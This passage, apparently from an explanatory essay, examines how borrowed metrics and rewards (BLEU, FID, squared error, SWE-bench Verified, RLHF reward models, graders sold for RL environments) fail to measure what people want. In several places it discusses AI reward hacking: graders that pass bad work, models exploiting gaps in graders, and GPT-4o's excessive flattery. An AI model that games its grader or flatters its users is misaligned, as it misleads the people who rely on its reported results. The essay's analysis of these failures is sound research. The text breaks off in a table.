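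Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, knew of only one earlier quantitative check of BLEU on dialogue, from 2015. In their example of how BLEU can fail, one speaker suggests seeing a film, and the reference reply declines and proposes something active. A program's reply that welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing is just as reasonable, but its BLEU score is zero.

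To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues had volunteers rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, the latter too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The ratings of two random halves of the judges correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets, so people largely agreed on what a good reply was. Almost none of the replies shared a four-word sequence with the reference. A larger sample might have produced somewhat better correlations, and BLEU may work better for dialogue systems with less freedom in what to say.

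Scoring image captions posed a similar problem. In a 2015 contest on Microsoft's COCO collection of photographs, a leading program scored about 0.31 on BLEU and human-written captions scored about 0.22, but human judges clearly preferred the human-written ones.

The broadest check is Ehud Reiter's 2018 paper *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, which gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter took his standard from medicine, where a German institute accepts a substitute measurement only if it correlates with patients' outcomes at roughly 0.7 or more. Most correlations met that standard when researchers used BLEU to compare whole translation programs, but correlations were poor for single translated texts. For programs that generate text from data or other non-text input, they were poor both for whole programs and for single texts. Of the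 six correlations for other kinds of language program, five were low. The sixth, from a study of summarising, was high, so a metric doesn't always fail when it is moved to a new task.

Even within translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied a lot. For English-to-German systems at WMT, a yearly contest for translation programs, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Reiter concluded that it is hard to predict whether BLEU will work in a new setting. None of the human evaluations in his review measured the effect on real users, so they validated BLEU only against ratings made under artificial conditions.

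### Why researchers kept using it

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8 per cent reported BLEU. About three-quarters used BLEU alone, without human judges, and that share rose to 82 per cent in the last two years. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said matched human judgement better. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89 per cent never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences.

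Cost explains only part of BLEU's persistence, because many of the neglected metrics are, like BLEU, almost free to compute once someone has paid for the reference translations. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, and because a difference in BLEU seemed easier to interpret. Even a good new metric has no past results to compare with, so researchers gain little by switching first. Reviewers added to the pressure, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric but not BLEU.

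Many of these scores were less comparable than they seemed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of the papers compared their systems with scores copied from other papers, often without knowing how the text had been prepared. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one system's Japanese-to-English translations from 25.5 to 27.8 on a scale of 100 by changing only details such as how they split words and punctuation. Human judges had ranked the same system first in a 2020 contest, even though it trailed the top BLEU score by 1.1 points, a gap that most papers would treat as real progress.

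Individual researchers acted sensibly in continuing to use BLEU, but none of their reasons depended on whether it measured quality in their task. This mechanism therefore differs from the portability trap that Selbst and colleagues describe.

### Judging faces and scans by features learned from photographs

Programs that generate images have a counterpart to BLEU. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both go through Inception, a neural network that learned to sort everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Its last layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. If μ stands for the average features of a set and Σ for how they vary together, with r for real and g for generated, then

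FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower distance is better. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the real and generated images' averages plus the squared difference between their spreads. If real images average 5 with a spread of 2, and generated images average 5 with a spread of 1, the distance is 1 because the generated images are too alike.

In 2017, FID's inventors tested it partly by adding blur, noise and black rectangles to photographs of celebrities, and FID rose as the damage increased. This is decent evidence that FID detects gross faults, but weaker evidence that it can compare two programs that both produce convincing faces, which is how researchers went on to use it. ImageNet has no category for faces, and in 2022 Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that on portraits FID responds strongly to things ImageNet does have categories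 for, such as clothing and hats. They also lowered FID considerably without improving the images, by choosing generated pictures whose mix of ImageNet categories matched that of the real ones.

Medical scans are even less like everyday photographs. *Enhanced Balancing GAN* (2020) chose FID over an older score for medical images because such images are unlike ImageNet. This solves only part of the problem, because FID compares scans with scans but still describes them with features learned from ImageNet. *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis* (2021) listed FID among the *de facto* standards. Some researchers replaced FID's Inception network with their own, but *Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images* (2022) pointed out that this made their distances impossible to compare with earlier results.

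*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) compared eleven feature networks on images from sixteen generators, covering four types of scan. Unexpectedly, the networks trained on ImageNet ranked the generators more consistently and closer to human judgement than those trained on medical images. So a score borrowed from another domain can work better than one made for the purpose, but only a test against human judgement could have revealed that.

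That result supports using FID to compare finished generators. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to metrics for medical AI, also recommends FID only for relative comparisons and warns that its statistical assumptions may fail on unusual images. But *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) uses the distance as a training loss, which is more demanding and needs its own validation.

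### Squared error and blurred weather forecasts

Loss functions also move to new domains. Statisticians have fitted equations by minimising squared error since the early nineteenth century, and developers of AI weather models adopted it as their usual training loss.

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of four neighbouring towns, each equally likely. A forecaster who names the right town has a total squared error of 0. Naming the wrong town brings a "double penalty" of 200, made up of 10² for the named town, which stayed dry, and 10² for the town that got wet. A forecast of no rain anywhere has an error of only 100, although it misses the storm.

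| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 mm on one town | 150 |
| No rain | 100 |
| 2.5 mm on every town | 75 |

The best forecast under squared error is light rain everywhere, even though that certainly won't happen. This forecast is the correct average, which is what people want for some purposes, but someone deciding whether to close a road needs to know that a heavy storm is possible.

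Meteorologists had known about the double penalty for years and had devised scores that give credit for a near miss. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, changed the loss itself. They split the error at each spatial scale into two parts. In simplified form, let a be the strength of the forecast's ups and downs relative to the real ones, and ρ how well the two line up. Then

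squared error = (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − ρ)

The first part penalises errors in strength, and the second penalises errors in position. Because a also appears in the second part, a model can reduce its penalty for misplaced storms by making all storms weaker. If ρ is 0.5, the total penalty is 1.0 for full-strength storms (a = 1) and 0.75 for half-strength ones. Subich and colleagues replaced the 2a with 2 × max(1, a²), so that weakening the storms no longer helps. The total penalty is now 1.25 at half strength and still 1.0 at full strength.

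They used the new loss for further training of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model. The finest detail the model represented properly went from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme winds improved. The European weather centre ECMWF instead trained a model to produce many forecasts of the same weather, using a score that meteorologists already used to judge such sets. It put the model into service in July 2025. In the storm example, this model could predict heavy rain in a different town in each forecast.

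### A coding benchmark that wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests from the project, including tests for the fix that the developers eventually made. The developers wrote these tests to check their own code, but the benchmark uses them to judge any solution. A test may, for example, check for a particular error message that isn't in the report.

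According to the SWE-bench website, human annotators reviewed every task in the benchmark to make sure that the description was clear and the tests were correct. After its release in August 2024, the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models, and OpenAI also made such measurements part of its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised people to stop relying on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The tests also pass inadequate work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written changes that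 had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.

The top score nevertheless kept rising, to 97 per cent by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If a test rejects correct solutions, a model can pass it only by matching details that the task never specified. Some of the last few points therefore probably reflect memory or luck rather than skill. The flaws mattered less in 2024, when models failed most tasks because the tasks were too hard for them.

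### Borrowed datasets and construct validity

People have studied these scores closely because they are widely used, so we can't tell from these cases how often borrowed scores fail. Wider surveys help a little. In 2021, Bernard Koch and colleagues traced which datasets machine-learning researchers use for which tasks. They found that researchers often adopt datasets created for other tasks, and that work on a given task has tended to concentrate on fewer datasets over time.

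A dataset can lose its original purpose as researchers reuse it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts the history of medical records from the Pima people of Arizona, which researchers have used thousands of times as a "toy" exercise for classification programs. The people who took part in the original research saw no significant fall in diabetes or obesity. Better scores on the exercise were unlikely to change that, although the exercise may be a good way to check that a program runs.

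Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their checks to AI benchmarks. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of something else. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other but also at 0.8 with a trivia quiz, the correlation between them is no evidence that they measure mathematics in particular.

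*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced or used benchmarks for language models. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The review, which includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks, is the best evidence so far that weak validation is common and not limited to a few notorious scores. But it covers only published research, and a company may test a model more thoroughly before relying on it.

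### How a flawed metric can drive progress

A good argument for automatic metrics is that they let researchers try far more ideas. Suppose a team has 100 possible changes to a program, of which half would improve it by one point and half would make it worse by one. An automatic metric classifies each change correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the team keeps every change the metric rates as an improvement, it keeps 35 good changes and 15 bad ones, for a gain of 20 points. If the team instead used human judges who are never wrong, but could afford to have them check only ten changes, it would find about five good ones, for a gain of about five points.

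BLEU seems to have served machine translation well. Research guided largely by it led to the neural systems that Google adopted in 2016, and human raters found that these made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the old system on simple sentences. Squared error also served weather forecasters well for a time. GraphCast, which was trained to minimise it, predicted cyclone tracks better than ECMWF's leading conventional model, even though its storms were too weak.

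But the metric, like software tests on hard tasks, becomes less reliable once good results are scarce. If only ten of the 100 changes are improvements, the team keeps seven good changes and 27 bad ones, and the program gets 20 points worse. The calculation also depends on the metric's mistakes being random. A metric with a consistent bias will lead everyone who uses it to make the same kind of mistake.

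### Replacing BLEU

Translation researchers eventually found a better metric because WMT collected human judgements every year. These judgements revealed BLEU's weaknesses and provided training data for learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", compared metrics' scores with detailed error counts, mostly by professional translators. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation, and learned metrics took the top places. This was twenty years after BLEU appeared, whereas OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

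Developers soon began to use the new metrics to improve their systems as well as to evaluate them. One technique has a program produce many translations of a sentence and uses a metric to help pick the best. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tried this on English-to-Chinese translation, using COMET to choose among 20 candidates per sentence. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. People generally do prefer translations chosen this way, so some of the improvement is real. But COMET overstates the improvement, and so do related metrics trained on similar data, so using one of those for the final evaluation doesn't remove the bias.

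This may explain a surprising result at the 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU's ranking of translation systems agreed with the human ranking better than the ranking from COMET's 2022 version did, by 0.770 to 0.709, where 1 is full agreement. In an analysis of systems that had been tuned to metrics, using a narrower selection of systems raised COMET to 0.770 and barely changed BLEU. The 2025 texts were also longer and harder and covered more languages, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. General language models that were simply asked to rate the translations did best when they were strong enough, with GPT-4.1 at 0.849.

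WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every system entered in the 2026 contest, except obviously broken ones or, if there were too many entries, the weakest few. It also said it would publish no preliminary ranking from automatic scores. Human judging is practical for an annual contest, but not for training a model on millions of scored attempts.

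## How reward maximisation moved from games to recommendation, robots and language models

Applying reinforcement learning to a new field requires a score that takes very little effort to obtain for each attempt. Games already have one, but developers had to find or build a substitute for recommendation, robotics and language.

### The formal problem

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe such a problem by six things: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the reward function R, the transition rule T (which gives the probability of each next state), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the starting state s₀. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest

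J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything that chance affects.

The discount factor, γ, is part of the objective, so someone has to choose it as well as the reward. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now or 12 three steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 12 × 0.9³, or about 8.7, so the agent does best to take the 10. If γ is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 11.6, so the agent does best to wait.

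REINFORCE, one of the oldest learning procedures of this kind, tries a policy and then adjusts the probability of each action it took according to the discounted reward that followed. As in the Tinker tutorial, the procedure is the same whatever the reward counts, whether game points, clicks or dollars. Silver, Singh and colleagues say in *Reward is enough* (2021) that reinforcement learners may work across many rewards and environments "with minimal or even zero modification".

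### Games

DeepMind's 2015 Atari system learned to play dozens of video games from the screen image and the score. The games' makers had already decided what earned points. Scores were far larger in some games than in others, so during training DeepMind counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This let it use the same settings for every game, but it made the objective less accurate, because a system trained this way treats a gain of 1,000 points the same as a gain of 10. The researchers judged the finished system by the real scores, which would have shown any harm from the change.

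AlphaZero's only reward in Go was the result of the game. Silver and colleagues point out that earlier Go researchers used separate objectives for different parts of the game, such as pattern recognition for shapes and local search for tactics. AlphaZero learned all these skills from wins and losses.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this success did not carry over directly beyond games. Games are closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas developers elsewhere faced "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

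### YouTube

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) used REINFORCE to choose among millions of YouTube videos for billions of users. Watching videos has no final score as a game does, so they took the reward from records of user behaviour, such as clicks and time spent watching.

The main technical obstacle was that these records covered only videos that earlier versions of the recommender had chosen to show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the problem with ten items, whose rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old recommender shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, the new one learns to favour each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old one showed it. Item 5 therefore scores 30 (5 × 6), while item 10 scores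 only 10 (10 × 1). The correction divides by how often the old recommender chose each item, which gives item 10 the highest score.

Developers are still working on this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies it to a sequence of recommendations, which requires multiplying the corrections for successive steps. If the new recommender is twice as likely as the old one to make each of five choices, the record of those choices counts 32 times as much as it would without the corrections.

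The correction makes the recommender better at maximising its reward, but it doesn't show whether clicks and watch time are the right reward. In the simulation, item 10 is the best by definition. Chen and colleagues also checked their changes on live users, but their main measure was how long people watched. Three hours of viewing that someone later regrets would count as a success under both the reward and the test. YouTube has also surveyed viewers about which videos they valued, so it had some evidence besides watch time.

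### Robots

A robot's task often has a natural measure of success, such as whether it has turned a cup upside down. The trouble is that a robot that starts with random movements almost never succeeds, so it gets no reward to learn from. Engineers therefore give partial credit for progress, a practice called reward shaping. For a robot hand that has to turn an object, the reward might be

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × excess speed

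where rotation measures how near the object is to the desired angle, closeness how near the fingertips are to the object, and excess speed how far it spins above a limit. Each term is a guess about how to succeed. If a guess is wrong, the robot may settle for the partial credit, which is the danger that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes.

Choosing reward values is hard even for specialists. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said the results were less than ideal. The choice is harder still for household robots, because someone has to decide how much a scuffed wall should count against finishing a job quickly.

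Ma and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to write reward programs for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 programs. A simulated robot trains on each program that runs, and a separate fitness function, supplied with the benchmark, scores how well each trained robot does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of how training went, and writes 16 more. Five independent runs of five rounds each produce 400 reward programs for a single task.

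Ma and colleagues tested rewards written by GPT-4 on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. These rewards matched or beat those of human experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other. GPT-4 had an advantage because the fitness function used to judge the results had also guided its search, though the learning settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards.

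In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the training reward, but people still defined success. On the two-handed tasks, the fitness function is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, which is easy to validate, at least in a simulator. Eureka is therefore good evidence that a machine can write a useful reward when it has a trusted measure of success. Where no such measure exists, Eureka can use written comments from people who have watched the robot move.

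### Language models

Answers to open questions have no natural score, so developers first relied on human judgement. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) gives the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard recipe. The model first learns from answers written by people. It then trains to raise its score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, as in the OpenAI project with the flipped sign.

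The reward model usually turns choices into scores with the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88 per cent. People never have to say what makes an answer good, and the network can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

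Silver and Sutton call human ratings of a language model's answers "prejudgement", because the rater decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it, like someone who rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason from rewards that involved no human judgement of individual answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, the rewards came from simple rule-based checks that compared the model's final answer with a known one, ran its code and verified the format of its response. Such rewards are much closer to a game score than human ratings are, because a persuasive wrong answer still doesn't match the known one.

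*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a first version, trained only on rule-based rewards, was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. The reward measured whether answers were correct, but not whether anyone could follow the reasoning. DeepSeek noticed the problem by reading the output, and added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. In the last stage of training, it also brought back a reward model for human preferences to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. Known answers therefore replaced human judgement in mathematics and coding, but not in R1's other work.

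For tasks with no known answer or reliable test, developers now often write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have another language model mark each attempt against it. A rubric for a company report might give a point each for stating revenue, naming the main risk and citing a source. A report that does all three but contains an invented figure would get full marks unless the rubric also penalised invention. To validate a rubric, developers have to check both the list and the marking.

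### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

Sutton's reward hypothesis offers reinforcement learning researchers a reason why one kind of objective should suit so many fields. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the hypothesis holds, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy defined it, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

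In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that perception, memory, language and social skill can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

The 2021 paper "Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence. Its example is an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and set up a corporation.

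If the paper is right, developers could produce a very capable system with a reward that nobody had thought much about. The pebble collector would be good at persuasion and engineering, but it would use both for something nobody needs. The paper doesn't recommend such rewards, and its kitchen robot example uses a measure of cleanliness that people might check from time to time. But it gives no reason to expect a powerful learner to have a well-chosen goal.

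Critics attacked the claim about intelligence on several grounds. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless. The complaint is partly fair, because almost any behaviour can be described afterwards as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues accept this but say they are making a stronger claim, that many abilities will arise from a reward that doesn't mention them. *Reward is not enough* (2022) calls reinforcement learning an incomplete framework for intelligence, though it doesn't dismiss the theory as another example of the law of the instrument.

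*Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, argues for rewards made up of several separate numbers. A single number can give very different results the same score, as in OpenAI's example of a security grader. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent any weighted combination of aims. That is true, but someone has to choose the weights before seeing how the learner will behave under them.

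### Goals that no reward can express

Abel and colleagues tested the reward hypothesis mathematically for Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current step. They proved that for some tasks, no such reward captures the task.

One of their examples works like this in everyday terms. A robot paints one room and then another, each either red or blue, and its owner wants the two rooms to be different colours. When the robot reaches the second room, it has no record of what it did in the first. The reward can depend only on the present room and its colour. Add up the total rewards for the two good plans:

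(red first + blue second) + (blue first + red second)

Together, the two bad plans, red–red and blue–blue, contain the same four terms as the two good plans, so both pairs have the same combined total. The good plans therefore can't both score higher than the bad ones, whatever numbers the owner picks. Discounting the second room doesn't help, because it changes both totals equally.

The owner can solve this by giving the robot a record of the first colour and rewarding a different second colour. In general, though, letting the reward depend on the past makes learning harder. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible histories.

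Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no matching reward. They also found an efficient way, using linear programming, to construct a reward when one exists and to detect when none does. But the method needs a full description of the environment and a list of what counts as acceptable, which people usually lack outside small examples.

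They show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, yet have no single reward that works in all of them. Someone moving to a new setting may therefore need a different reward, even if the old one was well tested and the goal hasn't changed.

Bowling and colleagues reply that Abel and colleagues define a goal by the behaviour it requires, which leaves the agent too little to work out. They start with preferences between possible histories, and prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when those preferences obey five rules. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The fifth is roughly that adding the same first step to two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor.

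The painting example breaks the fifth rule, because choosing red for the first room reverses which colour the owner wants in the second. Bowling and colleagues also accept that a person might be unable to compare justice and mercy, which would break the rule that any two outcomes can be ranked. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards made of several numbers can always pick out a given set of acceptable fixed policies, which supports the case against relying on a single number.

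These results establish when a correct reward exists, but not how to find it or whether clicks are a good stand-in for what viewers want.

### Does the trained system pursue its reward?

Even a correct reward doesn't determine what the trained system will do. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and need not become the system's goal. Suppose people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward, its training has given it no particular tendency to press the button.

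Turner argues that systems selected for getting a lot of reward need not pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic success, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selection also can't separate the reward from whatever goes along with it. If the target in training is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the target.

Turner was writing mainly about methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for moves that it predicts will lead to a win.

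In a later essay, TurnTrout withdrew part of the argument. He had assumed that a learner would have no information about reward early in training, when its goals form. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen a tendency to seek reward. He now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing the task.

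Developers therefore have to check the trained system as well as the reward. A robot trained on a perfect measure of tidiness may have learned to clear away everything on the floor, including the cat's food. Developers can discover this only by testing the robot in situations unlike those it trained in.

### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They want to replace human ratings with "grounded" rewards, meaning signals from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. They say such signals are plentiful, and their examples include profit, sales, likes, crop yields, energy use and pain.

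Grounded rewards, which come from the world rather than a rater's judgement, are an improvement where a rater can't foresee what will work. They also let a system discover something that every expert would have marked down. But a signal from the world can still measure the wrong thing. For example, beta blockers lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. Likes are as grounded as heart rate, and a social media company might maximise them in ways that harm its users.

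Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could choose and combine reward signals to suit the user's goal. If someone asks for help getting fitter, it might start with heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mix based on how satisfied the user is. They argue that people could correct a bad reward this way before it did great harm, but do not guarantee perfect alignment.

Like the repeated corrections that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, this depends on people noticing the harm in time. Silver and Sutton themselves expect systems that act alone for long periods to give people fewer chances to intervene. User satisfaction also conveys little information. *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that systems should learn from what happens but objects that people also learn a great deal from one another through language. If a fitness plan is hurting a user's knee, she can explain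 that in one sentence, but a satisfaction score of 2 out of 5 leaves out nearly all of it.

### Reinforcement learning's share of computing

Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step in making a language model. Lambert compares the computing time it uses with that of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The figures are in millions of GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip used for an hour.

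| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate, because its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, didn't say how many chips it used for pretraining. Pretraining also took less than three days, which makes the ratio look larger. Lambert warns that counting GPU-hours overstates reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because the chips spend much of their reinforcement learning time generating attempts, which uses less of their capacity.

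Company-wide figures show the same trend. Lambert shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67 to 7 per cent of their computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rise from 5 to 55 per cent. The latest quarters are projections, but the change is far too large to be explained by how people count.

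Pretraining uses the same objective for nearly all text, but reinforcement learning needs a separate way to score each kind of task. Lambert puts the number of training environments at about a million. His lecture treats reinforcement learning at the largest scale as mostly a matter of engineering, stability and speed. He says the learning signal is important but comes mainly from preparing the data, which he leaves for another time. Dividing a course this way is reasonable, and it fits Russell's complaint that people who study optimisers take the objective as given.

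### The market for training tasks

Specialist suppliers now do much of the work of writing objectives. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), published by Epoch AI. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task pairs an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, with a grader.

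Mathematics and coding came first because their answers were easy to check. Suppliers now see strong growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder said that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This supports Wei's view that developers train models on tasks where people can verify success. But a founder also said in the interviews that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't improve other abilities as much, and an interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Developers are apparently willing to move away from mathematics, where answers can be checked best, when they want other skills.

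Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while a copy of a complicated product, such as the messaging program Slack, can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still much less than the cost of computing. OpenAI's computing for research and development was projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026.

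The supplier Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task bought for $200 wastes twelve times its price in computing. If one task in ten is useless, the average waste is $240 per task bought, and a developer could sensibly spend up to that much per task on checks that caught every fault.

That calculation covers only tasks from which the model learns nothing. A grader that accepts bad work is worse, because it trains the model to produce more of it, and users then bear some of the harm. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

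The checks are uneven, though. A researcher complained that many of the environments on sale are useless because people often use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites. Suppliers said the hardest part of growing was keeping up quality, since they have to manage many contractors and make sure none of them simply get a language model to do the work.

Buyers also filter tasks by difficulty. A model learns from the differences between its attempts, so a task that it always passes or always fails is no use. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of including a success. But a low pass rate may mean either that the task is hard or that the model occasionally finds a gap in the grader. Both kinds of task look equally suitable for training until someone reads the successful attempts.

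Suppliers are also trying to make environments more like real workplaces. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that builds simulated firms with their own code, support tickets, email and chat. This could bring tests closer to what employers want, because an agent in such a firm has to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. But simulated customers may still react differently from real ones.

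Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra raised this problem in a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into an environment, but a gap between the simulation and the real world persists. He thought this unlikely because models already apply some of what they learn from reinforcement learning to new situations. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, agreed that such a gap could hold back progress and added that models may not be able to check their own work well enough.

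## Does a stronger optimiser make a flawed objective more harmful?

A gap between a score and what people want does little harm while the optimiser is too weak to find it. To test whether a stronger optimiser does more harm, researchers can keep a flawed objective fixed and make the optimiser stronger. They need a second measure that they trust to see the harm, so most of these experiments use simulations or a program that stands in for human judges.

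### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and judged the agents by a "true" reward, which the researchers had also written. They repeated this with neural networks whose number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

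As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

| Flaw in the reward | Example | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right considerations, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| A different measure of the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Measuring only part of the area | Speed only near the point where cars merge | 1 of 1 |

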